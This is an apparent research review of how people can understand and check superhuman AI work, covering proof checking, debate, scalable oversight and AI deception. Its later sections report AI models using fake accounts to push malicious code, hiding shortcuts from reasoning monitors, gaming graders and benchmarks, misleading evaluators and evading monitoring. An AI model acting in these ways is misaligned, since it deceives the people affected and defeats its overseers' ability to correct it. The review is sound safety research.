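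Multiplication thus has the two properties that seemed hard to combine, for a reason that a good high school student could follow. But the conjecture concerns maps from ordinary three-dimensional space to itself, and the pairs (*L*, *Q*) do not form such a space. (The coordinates are complex numbers, but this does not affect the idea.) Tao restricts the pairs with two equations, one fixing the scale and the other selecting a three-dimensional slice of the cubics. Apart from symmetries, there are only three kinds of slice, and for one of them the allowed pairs form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space.

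Tao proved that last step by calculation, but wrote that he did not have "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this miracle". His account replaced more than a thousand apparent coincidences with a few. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen took a different approach. They found simple properties that explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but left its coefficients as an open problem.

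The mathematicians explained the counterexample with ideas they already had. They did not extract a new concept from Fable, and Tao's account does not describe how the model arrived at the formula. People can therefore understand a superhuman system's result while learning very little about the system. That may be enough for a mathematician who wants to use the result, but not for someone who wants to know how the system will behave in another situation.

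### What makes machine knowledge teachable

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine's discovery can change how people solve problems under three conditions: people are unlikely to find it themselves, they can learn it and pass it on, and they can see that it works better.

In one experiment, 1,155 people played a game in which each move won or lost points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. A small learning program found it after about five minutes of training, but only one of the 600 people in the groups without machines did. In 15 other groups, three programs played only in the first of five generations, and each later generation could watch players from the one before. People learned the strategy in all 15 groups. They still used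 it in the last generation in 9 of the groups, but had lost it by then in the other 6.

The program had an advantage because it searched without people's reluctance to lose points. The strategy it found was easy to understand and fits in one sentence. In each generation that could learn it, roughly 30 to 50 percent of the people in the groups with programs described it in writing. In pilot experiments, strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves were too complex for people to learn and pass on.

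The same distinction helps explain the other cases. AlphaZero may have searched a huge number of positions before choosing to provoke the pawn, but a grandmaster can see the point in a few moves. The formula for the Jacobian counterexample is complicated, but most of it follows from multiplying two polynomials. In both cases, a short idea accounts for much of the result. If a system's superiority comes from millions of small adjustments that no short idea sums up, people may learn only that it works. Brinkmann and colleagues give AlphaFold as a possible example. It predicts protein shapes at a superhuman level, but its discoveries have not yet given scientists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

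Whether an idea is short also depends on the learner. Tao's explanation is short for someone who knows algebra, and AlphaZero's plans make sense to people who have spent their lives studying chess. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) gives an example from interpretability. Researchers trained a small network to do arithmetic on remainders, and it developed a method based on rotations around a circle, using mathematics nobody had taught it. The researchers could decode the method only because they had enough mathematical training to recognize that mathematics.

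### Whether learning can keep pace

Park worries that AI will produce results faster than people can understand them, while the number of people who can understand them shrinks. He describes a proof as "a product" and understanding as "a capacity." People can store a proof, but they have to keep training new experts to preserve the ability to interpret, question and extend it.

His main example is the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the upper limit that Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946, using methods from a distant part of number theory. The same day, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that verified the argument. They also had to discuss, simplify and improve it before other mathematicians could readily build on it.

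This is encouraging because experts could follow a proof that had escaped people for 80 years. But explaining that one result took nine specialists, and an AI company can run many copies of a model on many problems at once, so results may come faster than experts can explain them. Park reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year, Harvard has cut its overall doctoral intake by more than half, and Chicago has announced a 30 percent cut. Park, whose essay calls for more public funding, attributes the cuts mainly to budgets and university restructuring. The cuts suggest that fewer experts will be available to absorb AI results later, but they don't show that mathematicians already understand less.

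AI could also speed up explanation. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the counterexample and confirm several of his calculations. If models became good at finding the short idea behind a long proof, experts could absorb more results, and people outside the field could follow more of them. But a mathematician would still need time to learn each idea, however quickly a model wrote the explanation.

People probably can't learn everything that superhuman systems discover, even if they could understand each discovery. They will have to choose which ones to study, as scientists already do when they rely on results from other fields. A mathematician can study only the few AI proofs that her own work depends on. An AI company that lets a model redesign its safety training has less choice, because the people responsible need to understand that design even if it can't be explained briefly.

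## Can people check work that they cannot follow?

People can check some work that they cannot follow. A computer can verify a proof even if nobody understands how an AI system arrived at it, which matters because AI produces more results than people have time to study. But most decisions about values have no such test, so people still have to judge them. Researchers have designed ways for AI systems to help people judge, but these methods work in only some experiments, and all of them rely on people to get something right.

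### Why checking can be easier than finding

A person could find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 by dividing 8,051 by each prime number in turn. The first 22 primes fail, but the next one, 83, works, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. If somebody else gives her the two numbers, she can check them with one multiplication, without knowing how he found them or whether he is usually honest.

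The difference becomes enormous for larger numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a practical time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, base their approach to supervising superhuman AI on the same principle that verifying a solution is easier than finding one.

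Logical formulas are another example, used in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026). Finding true-or-false values that make a long formula true can be very hard, but anyone who has the values can check them by substituting them into the formula. The exponential time hypothesis held that the time needed to find such values grows exponentially with the number of variables. An OpenAI system disproved this in October 2026. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the result does not establish that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Checking still has an advantage over finding, but a smaller one than most computer scientists had assumed.

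### Machine-checked proof

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a mathematical statement and a proof of it. A small core program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and results it has already accepted. Someone who wants to rely on the result has to understand the statement, including its definitions, and trust the core program, but doesn't have to read the proof.

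This kind of checking can now be very fast. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which is roughly that a wave can focus extremely sharply only for a short time. By 2019 mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions. An OpenAI model produced a proof for all dimensions on October 18, 2026, and OpenAI had a complete Lean version the next day, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (Yang, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. The proof also settled two other central problems in the field.

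Translating a proof into a form that a computer can check used to take years. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. He and his colleagues completed a machine-checked version in 2014. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on October 6, 2026, included Lean versions of proofs along with a broad range of other results. The following month, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that AI's ability to "autoformalize" proofs was changing mathematics.

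Understanding a result can still take much longer than checking it. OpenAI also had a Lean proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false, but Yang reports that the company asked three experts to lead the work of studying and explaining the result. Two of them had helped propose the hypothesis.

A proof checker also does not check whether a statement means what people think it means. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that every safe bridge design can carry 40 tons, but she accidentally defines "safe" so that no design qualifies. The statement is then true because there are no "safe" designs to contradict it. Lean will accept a correct proof of the statement, even though it is useless to the engineer.

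People also have to notice which claims the checker covered. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers about four-dimensional spaces that have the topology of a sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists. That is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the papers also claim that infinitely many such spaces exist, which does not follow from the existence of one.

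### Why decisions about values are different

A proof checker checks work against a statement that people have already settled on, but when people make decisions about values, they often disagree about what that statement should be.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for rules about which patients should get intensive care beds first. A computer could prove that the rules never assign one bed to two patients, or that they ignore a patient's race, but it could not prove that the hospital should try to save the most lives rather than the most years of life. If the hospital chose one of these as its formal goal, a checker could confirm that the rules meet it, even if the goal left out something important. The decision also depends on facts that no proof can supply, such as how many patients will arrive next week.

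Work on AI reasoning has the same limitation. Developers can train models called process reward models to rate each step of another model's reasoning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for this method as promising in mathematics, where people can verify the steps, but notes that open-ended work by AI agents often has no answers to check against.

### How a fallible person can verify something

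When no program can check the work, people have to, and they make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the reliability of such checks with two rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries it out incorrectly.

In a standard example of this kind of check, a color-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. He can always tell if the balls differ in color, but if they are identical he can only guess, and will be wrong about half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so if he answers correctly that many times, she can be confident that the balls are different even though she cannot see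 the difference.

Now suppose that in 5 percent of rounds she misremembers whether she swapped the balls. If she insists on 20 correct answers out of 20, she will reject an honest friend almost two-thirds of the time. But if she accepts 16 or more, an honest friend passes more than 99 percent of the time and a guesser less than 1 percent. So she can tolerate her own mistakes if they are independent and she knows roughly how common they are. But nobody knows how often a check would pass a wrong answer to a question such as whether the hospital's rules are fair.

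### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for people to judge only a small part of a hard question. Two AI systems each give an answer and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and developers train both systems to win. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

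"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two systems debating where a person should go on vacation. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first system points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If both systems make their best arguments, the person only has to judge the last point on which they disagree, rather than weigh everything there is to know about both places.

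A debate about prime numbers shows how much work this can save. One system states how many primes there are below a million and how many of those are below 500,000, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the number for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. They keep halving the range until, after about 20 rounds, one number is left. The judge does some addition and subtraction and checks whether that number is prime, instead of testing a million numbers.

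Irving and colleagues generalized this result. Let *H* be a quick procedure that the judge can carry out on a question *q*. On her own, she can settle questions of the form *H*(*q*). If an AI system proposes an answer *x* for her to check, she can settle questions of the form

there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) is true,

which are the problems in NP. If a second system looks for an objection *y*, she can settle

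there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) is true.

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy, not a prediction. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of such problems, and that a theory of oversight should focus on what AI can learn.

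*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example, in which one AI system writes a large change to a program and another looks for faults. Their disagreement narrows from a function to one step in it, and then to which version of a software library the company uses. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

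People who work on debate differ in how much they hope a person will understand. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* expresses the hope that a person will end up fully understanding why an answer is correct. In the debates about primes and software, however, she understands only the last step and relies on the opponent to have found the weakest point, so she is mostly checking the answer without understanding it.

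Debate still requires a person who can judge the final point correctly and has no biases that a debater could exploit. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that meeting this requirement may become harder as the capability gap grows, because a debate could become too long to follow, or the judge could be unable to follow the reasoning behind either the truth or a sophisticated lie. It proposes that AI systems resolve their disagreements cooperatively, using techniques from human mediation.

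### Errors that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests of debate with human debaters and judges. On physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that it has factors without revealing what they are. To deny this, a dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that there are no prime factors below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot tell which without finding a factor. He can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can give the same reply to a correct argument. In this simple case the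 judge might notice that the dishonest argument is suspicious, but Barnes and Christiano found no easy way to tell flawed arguments from correct ones in their physics debates.

Long arguments are also hard to check because small doubts add up. If an argument has 100 necessary steps and the judge is 99 percent sure of each, she should be only about 37 percent sure of the conclusion, assuming the steps are independent. If an argument has one flaw in 1,000 steps, she has only a 5 percent chance of finding it by checking 50 steps at random.

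*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that debaters may not be able to avoid the problem by writing out every step for a person or a computer to check. Even if an AI can state its argument briefly in its own terms, the version that people could judge may be too long to produce.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that one system, the prover, divides its claim into parts and a second, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a probability that it considers too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that part. The prover's reward depends on how wrong the probability was. Suppose one of ten parts is false and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each part a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover again hides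 the error among ten smaller parts, the estimate will typically be off by only 1 point, so obfuscation earns the prover very little.

However, an honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. If each part has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most *ρε* of changing, for some fairly small *ρ*. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a *ρ* of 4. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be correct has a *ρ* of 1,000.

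The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones. It is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence than to long proofs, for which people can use Lean. The result is still theoretical and delicate. The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected.

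### Dividing the task, or learning from a weaker teacher

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes factored cognition, in which a person divides a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time. In iterated amplification, which builds on this idea, a person works with several AI assistants to answer questions she could not answer alone. Developers train a new AI to do what she and the assistants did together, and copies of it become her assistants for harder questions. She has to divide each task without losing anything important, which can be difficult because some problems appear only when the parts are combined. For example, a flood expert and a traffic expert might each approve their part of a plan for a flood barrier that would block the only evacuation route.

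In recursive reward modeling, AI helps people evaluate AI work. Developers might train a model to check citations, a task people can judge. People could then use that model to help evaluate whole research reports, and use those evaluations to train another model that writes reports or helps with even harder evaluations. For this to work, people have to judge the simplest tasks well and notice when their assistants mislead them. If each of ten stages independently had a 95 percent chance of preserving people's standards, the chance that all ten did would be only about 60 percent.

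Weak-to-strong generalization relies on what the stronger model already knows. Developers train it on answers from a weaker supervisor and hope it learns what the supervisor meant without copying the supervisor's mistakes. This is plausible if the mistakes are random, but the stronger model will probably learn a mistake that the supervisor makes every time. In experiments, strong models have outperformed the weak models that supervised them. But Mai and colleagues point out that the supervisor must be able to give useful feedback on at least some examples, which may not always be possible. They also cite a finding by Shin, Cooper and Sala that the approach depends on training examples that contain both easy and hard patterns.

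### What the experiments have found

In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran an experiment in which the judge, a simple image classifier, had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy was 88.9 percent when two debaters chose the pixels and 59.4 percent when they did not.

Experiments with language produced mixed results. In 2022, short debates between people did not make judges significantly more accurate at answering questions about a text. Studies in 2023 and 2024 compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Debate did better when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. A 2024 study found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently do better than having the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests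 that some of the earlier benefit came from showing judges evidence rather than from helping them check answers.

Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the capability gap between the overseer and the overseen system widens. They used four games: debate, the party game Mafia, wargames, and a game about flaws deliberately planted in code. They measured capability on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger. Engels and colleagues also studied nested oversight, in which people rely on a chain of AI systems that each oversee a stronger one.

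Elasky and colleagues then looked at when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a copy of that model, the critic, argued that the solution was right or wrong. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The last column of the table shows how much better the judge did with both the proposer and the critic than with the proposer alone. The score gives equal weight to verdicts on correct and incorrect solutions.

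| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

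Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarize what the critic had said. The debater's advantage in solving problems did not predict whether debate would help. This explanation of when debate helps is still a hypothesis, because it rests on only five pairings. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single critique.

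*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate as a way to train a model on mathematics problems. A weaker model judged whether the solutions were correct, and the trained model's reward was the share of eight votes in its favor. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, because it was learning to convince the judge. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent when an answer key determined the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap in peak accuracy between training without a critic and training with an answer key.

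This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to at most 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The researchers acknowledge that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. They expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless developers prevent it.

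All the judges in those two studies were AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half started with a false belief about their topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a separate group that questioned a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

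Pooling people's independent votes and giving more weight to confident judges helped further. The accuracy of the pooled votes rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy further. Judgments made with at least 85 percent confidence after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, but they made up only about 28 percent of the total.

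These results show that debate can correct people's mistakes, but 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Five commercial AI models also served as judges. Before any debate, they chose correctly 85 to 93 percent of the time when the researchers had not given them a false belief. A person who asked one of these models for the answer would probably have been right more often than a person who judged a debate, but she would have been trusting the model without checking its answer. Debate did not reliably help the AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Replacing human judges with cheaper AI judges could therefore lose the benefit that Carro and colleagues found.

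### What two-way alignment adds

Shen and colleagues list scalable oversight among the challenges of alignment and point out that people may be unable to confirm that every step of a complex task respects their values. On the AI side, they suggest breaking a system's final goals into smaller actions that people can interpret and control. On the human side, they suggest practice in simulated scenarios with quick feedback, dashboards that alert people to problems, and monitoring tools that learn an AI's normal behavior and flag departures from it.

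These tools would help people notice unusual behavior, but they would miss errors that a system makes routinely. Shen and colleagues do not specify how a person would judge an unfamiliar result once a dashboard had flagged it. Debate and decomposition are attempts to answer that question.

The human side of alignment could also improve those methods, since they all depend on a human judge. Elasky and colleagues found that AI judges benefited from a critic only when they checked its claims. If the same is true of people, training them to check claims could matter as much as building better debaters. Shen and colleagues also suggest that groups validate AI outputs together, which fits Carro and colleagues' results, provided that people vote independently. Neither study tested whether training makes people better judges.

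Mai and colleagues make the most direct attempt to combine two-way alignment with scalable oversight. They pair a superhuman planner with a regularly retrained human-level AI that solves and rates the planner's subtasks.

The method removes a weakness of iterated amplification, because people no longer have to divide the tasks, but it depends on the part-to-complete hypothesis. That hypothesis would fail if the planner combined harmless steps into a harmful plan, as the restaurant-booking agent did. The human-level AI also has to apply the same values to every part, which Mai and colleagues assume it will.

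Their reward formula could make this problem worse. It adds up the ratings of the parts, so if the ratings are positive, the planner can increase its reward by dividing a task into many trivial parts. More of the important decisions would then be about how to combine the parts, which nobody rates. Averaging the ratings would remove that incentive. A critic, as in debate, might also help, because anyone can understand the objection that a plan books six tables for one dinner.

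Mai and colleagues suggest using an approach known as sandwiching to test the hypothesis that good parts lead to good wholes. Non-experts would give feedback on parts of a task, and researchers would then compare the finished work with the standards of experts, who can judge the whole. This could show whether the hypothesis holds for tasks within experts' abilities, but could not show directly that it holds for tasks beyond them.

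### Harms that outputs do not reveal

All these methods assume that a capable enough critic could find a serious problem by examining the AI's work. Adam Kalai challenged that assumption in the 2025 tutorial by Shen and colleagues. He gave the example of a program with a hidden security flaw that even a superintelligent overseer might not detect, and noted similar difficulties with messages hidden in text.

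The reason is closely related to the factoring example. Someone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the product, which others cannot practically work out. She can easily prove that she knows them, but she can also keep them secret. Similarly, whoever creates a program may be able to hide something in it that no one else can find. A second debater would have no error to point to, and dividing the program into parts would not expose one.

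Overseers have some advantages over an AI system that they would not have over a person. Kalai mentioned that they can examine the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs, rewind the model and run it in simulations. He also presented consensus sampling, which combines several models and produces an output only if enough of them rate it as likely. A harmful output that only one model would produce is unlikely to get through, even if nobody can recognize it as harmful. But this protection fails if too many of the models share a hidden fault.

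People could also require a program's creator to supply a machine-checked proof that the program lacks a particular kind of flaw. They would not have to search for the flaw themselves, because they would reject any program without a valid proof. This is possible only for flaws that people can define precisely, which excludes most of the ways advice about a hospital, a school or a law could be harmful.

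## What happens if the system misleads the people who rely on it?

A person who cannot follow a system's reasoning can still trust it based on how often it has been right. This kind of trust requires the least understanding, but deception threatens it. If the system behaves well only when it is being checked, its record is poor evidence of how it will behave the rest of the time. Supporters of bidirectional alignment and researchers who want to build a different kind of AI have both proposed solutions. Most of these would require people who cannot understand the system to trust another tool instead.

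### Four reasons for the same wrong answer

Suppose a doctor asks a language model whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and it wrongly says the lungs are clear. It may have made an ordinary error because the scan resembles healthy ones in its training data. Or it may have shown what researchers call sycophancy, agreeing with her because she had mentioned that the lungs looked clear, as it would have agreed if she had suspected pneumonia.

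The model may also have learned to be persuasive when it is wrong. If the people who rated its answers during training preferred confident explanations and missed some of the mistakes in them, training rewarded confident mistakes. Finally, the model may have deceived her strategically because doing so served one of its objectives, such as closing the case without a second reader.

She reads the same sentence in all four cases, but they call for different precautions. She can tally results to see how often the model makes errors, and she can reduce flattery by asking for its answer before she gives her own. To guard against persuasive mistakes, she can check its answers against lab results and ignore how convincing the answers sounded. These precautions work because the model's behavior in those three cases doesn't depend on whether it expects anyone to check, whereas a strategic deceiver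 may behave differently when it expects a check.

A tally can also hide a problem when the answers are correct. Shen and colleagues point out that AI systems may make correct decisions for incorrect reasons, which people find hard to detect. The doctor would count each such decision as a success until the faulty reasoning led to a wrong answer.

The four categories overlap, and training may push a system from one toward another. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, blame much of the danger on goals that designers never specified. Language models first learn to imitate human writing and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for answers that evaluators like. In this account, flattery is an early form of steering people, and a more capable system could steer them toward outcomes with higher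 stakes than a good rating.

### How human feedback can make mistakes more convincing

Evidence from much weaker models already shows that training on human approval can lead a model to mislead people. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with human feedback to answer questions about long texts and write computer programs, without telling them to mislead anyone. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each result was correct. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People's false positive rate, the share of wrong results that they accepted as right, rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programs.

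An increase of that size makes approval much weaker evidence. Suppose a reviewer approves 90 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. Her approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.90 ÷ 0.40, or 2.25. If training the model raises her approval rate for wrong answers to 64 percent, her approval multiplies the odds by only about 1.4, even though her own knowledge hasn't changed.

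Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct or the program passed all its tests. Correctness improved, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, this training did not improve the models' explanations, and unconvinced evaluators often chose "unsure". This reward removed much of the incentive to persuade, but it did not help people recognize correct answers. It also requires an answer key, which developers lack for many of the tasks where they would most want a superhuman system's help.

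The evaluators in these experiments were short of time, and current models make far fewer mistakes on such tasks. The false positive rates are therefore a poor guide to how often people accept wrong answers today. But the same incentive remains wherever developers reward approval from people who cannot reliably spot mistakes.

### Why passing more tests may prove nothing

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new AI system is deceptive. It runs a series of tests that an honest system always passes and a deceptive one passes with probability 0.9, independently each time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the system is deceptive after *n* passes is

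0.1 × 0.9^*n* ÷ (0.1 × 0.9^*n* + 0.9).

Ten passes reduce the chance from 10 percent to 3.7 percent, and fifty reduce it to about 0.06 percent. The hospital can learn this without understanding how the system works.

If a deceptive system can recognize the tests and always passes them, 0.9^*n* becomes 1^*n*, which is 1. The chance that the system is deceptive is then 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9), or 10 percent, however many tests the hospital runs. The hospital learns nothing from a pass because both kinds of system were certain to pass. The next table adds a deceptive system that fails only 1 test in 100.

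| Tests passed | Deceptive system passes 90% of tests | Deceptive system passes 99% of tests | Deceptive system passes every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.06% | 6.3% | 10% |
| 500 | Almost 0% | 0.07% | 10% |

In practice, the hospital will not know which column applies. Suppose it thinks that half of deceptive systems would recognize its tests. Passes can then rule out only the other half, so the chance of deception never falls below about 5.3 percent. A person with calibrated trust would stop gaining confidence at that point, even as the system kept passing tests.

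Unlike other weaknesses of track records, such as slow results or changing conditions, this problem cannot be fixed by collecting more of the same data. The hospital needs evidence that would look different if the system were deceptive. That evidence might come from the system's internal workings, records of ordinary use, or tests that the system cannot distinguish from ordinary use. More capable systems will probably be better at telling tests from ordinary use.

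### Deception in a 2026 safety test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered real deception during a security exercise that was not designed to test for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice then, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code.

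The fake accounts meet the definition of deception because they misled the developer in a way that helped the model toward its goal. The model was pursuing a task the testers had set, so the incident is weaker evidence that it had hidden aims of its own. It also misled an outsider, and the testers found out what it had done.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models detecting that they were being tested. As in the hospital example, good behavior in the test cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict it.

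The same doubt applies to alignment benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies report their models' behavior. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is hard to tell whether a model that scores well on these benchmarks simply learned to game them during training.

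### Does written reasoning show what a model is doing?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text reflects what drives their behavior, an overseer can check it for plans to cheat rather than infer them from the results. This works only if the models have no incentive to leave such plans out of the text.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when Google created such an incentive by mistake. In one training run, the company applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone reading the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The penalty had taught the model to mention shortcuts less, so the fall in open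 discussion did not show that it was taking fewer.

Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. This policy keeps the text more useful as evidence, but developers who see a model planning to cheat must then find and change whatever rewards the cheating, instead of training the model not to write such things. Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, although it tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. The sabotage result is reassuring only to the extent that the model did not recognize the tests.

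Anthropic, like Google, has put pressure on written reasoning. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi, highlights Anthropic's disclosure in August 2026 that its training had exposed models' reasoning to grading. Even if graders intend no harm, scoring the reasoning along with the answer means that training favors reasoning they like to read.

People rarely read this text. Companies typically have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and reasoning, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. On December 2, 2026, the institute reported that its pre-release model tests indicated that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening.

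*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, published by AISI in May 2026, drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits about how oversight might change. Giving his own view, Taylor wrote that for now people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, for instance by monitoring their reasoning or because the systems admit it. He warned that oversight may get harder, because future systems may be better at subverting it and at recognizing their situation, and they will do tasks that people find harder to understand.

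### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A company that wants to show its models are safe has to combine many kinds of imperfect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It argued that the models probably lacked strong abilities to cause harm covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic knew about was unlikely to do much damage, and that severe misalignment it did not know about was very unlikely to affect all of a model's behavior. It also argued that safeguards would probably limit the harm if something did go wrong.

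Anthropic based the claim about unknown misalignment on experience with its earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behavior, a review of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of those models' alignment. These lines of evidence may share a weakness. If earlier models had undetected misalignment, experience with them would be falsely reassuring, and the same methods could miss it again in their successors. The report lists as one limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

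METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, reviewed this argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

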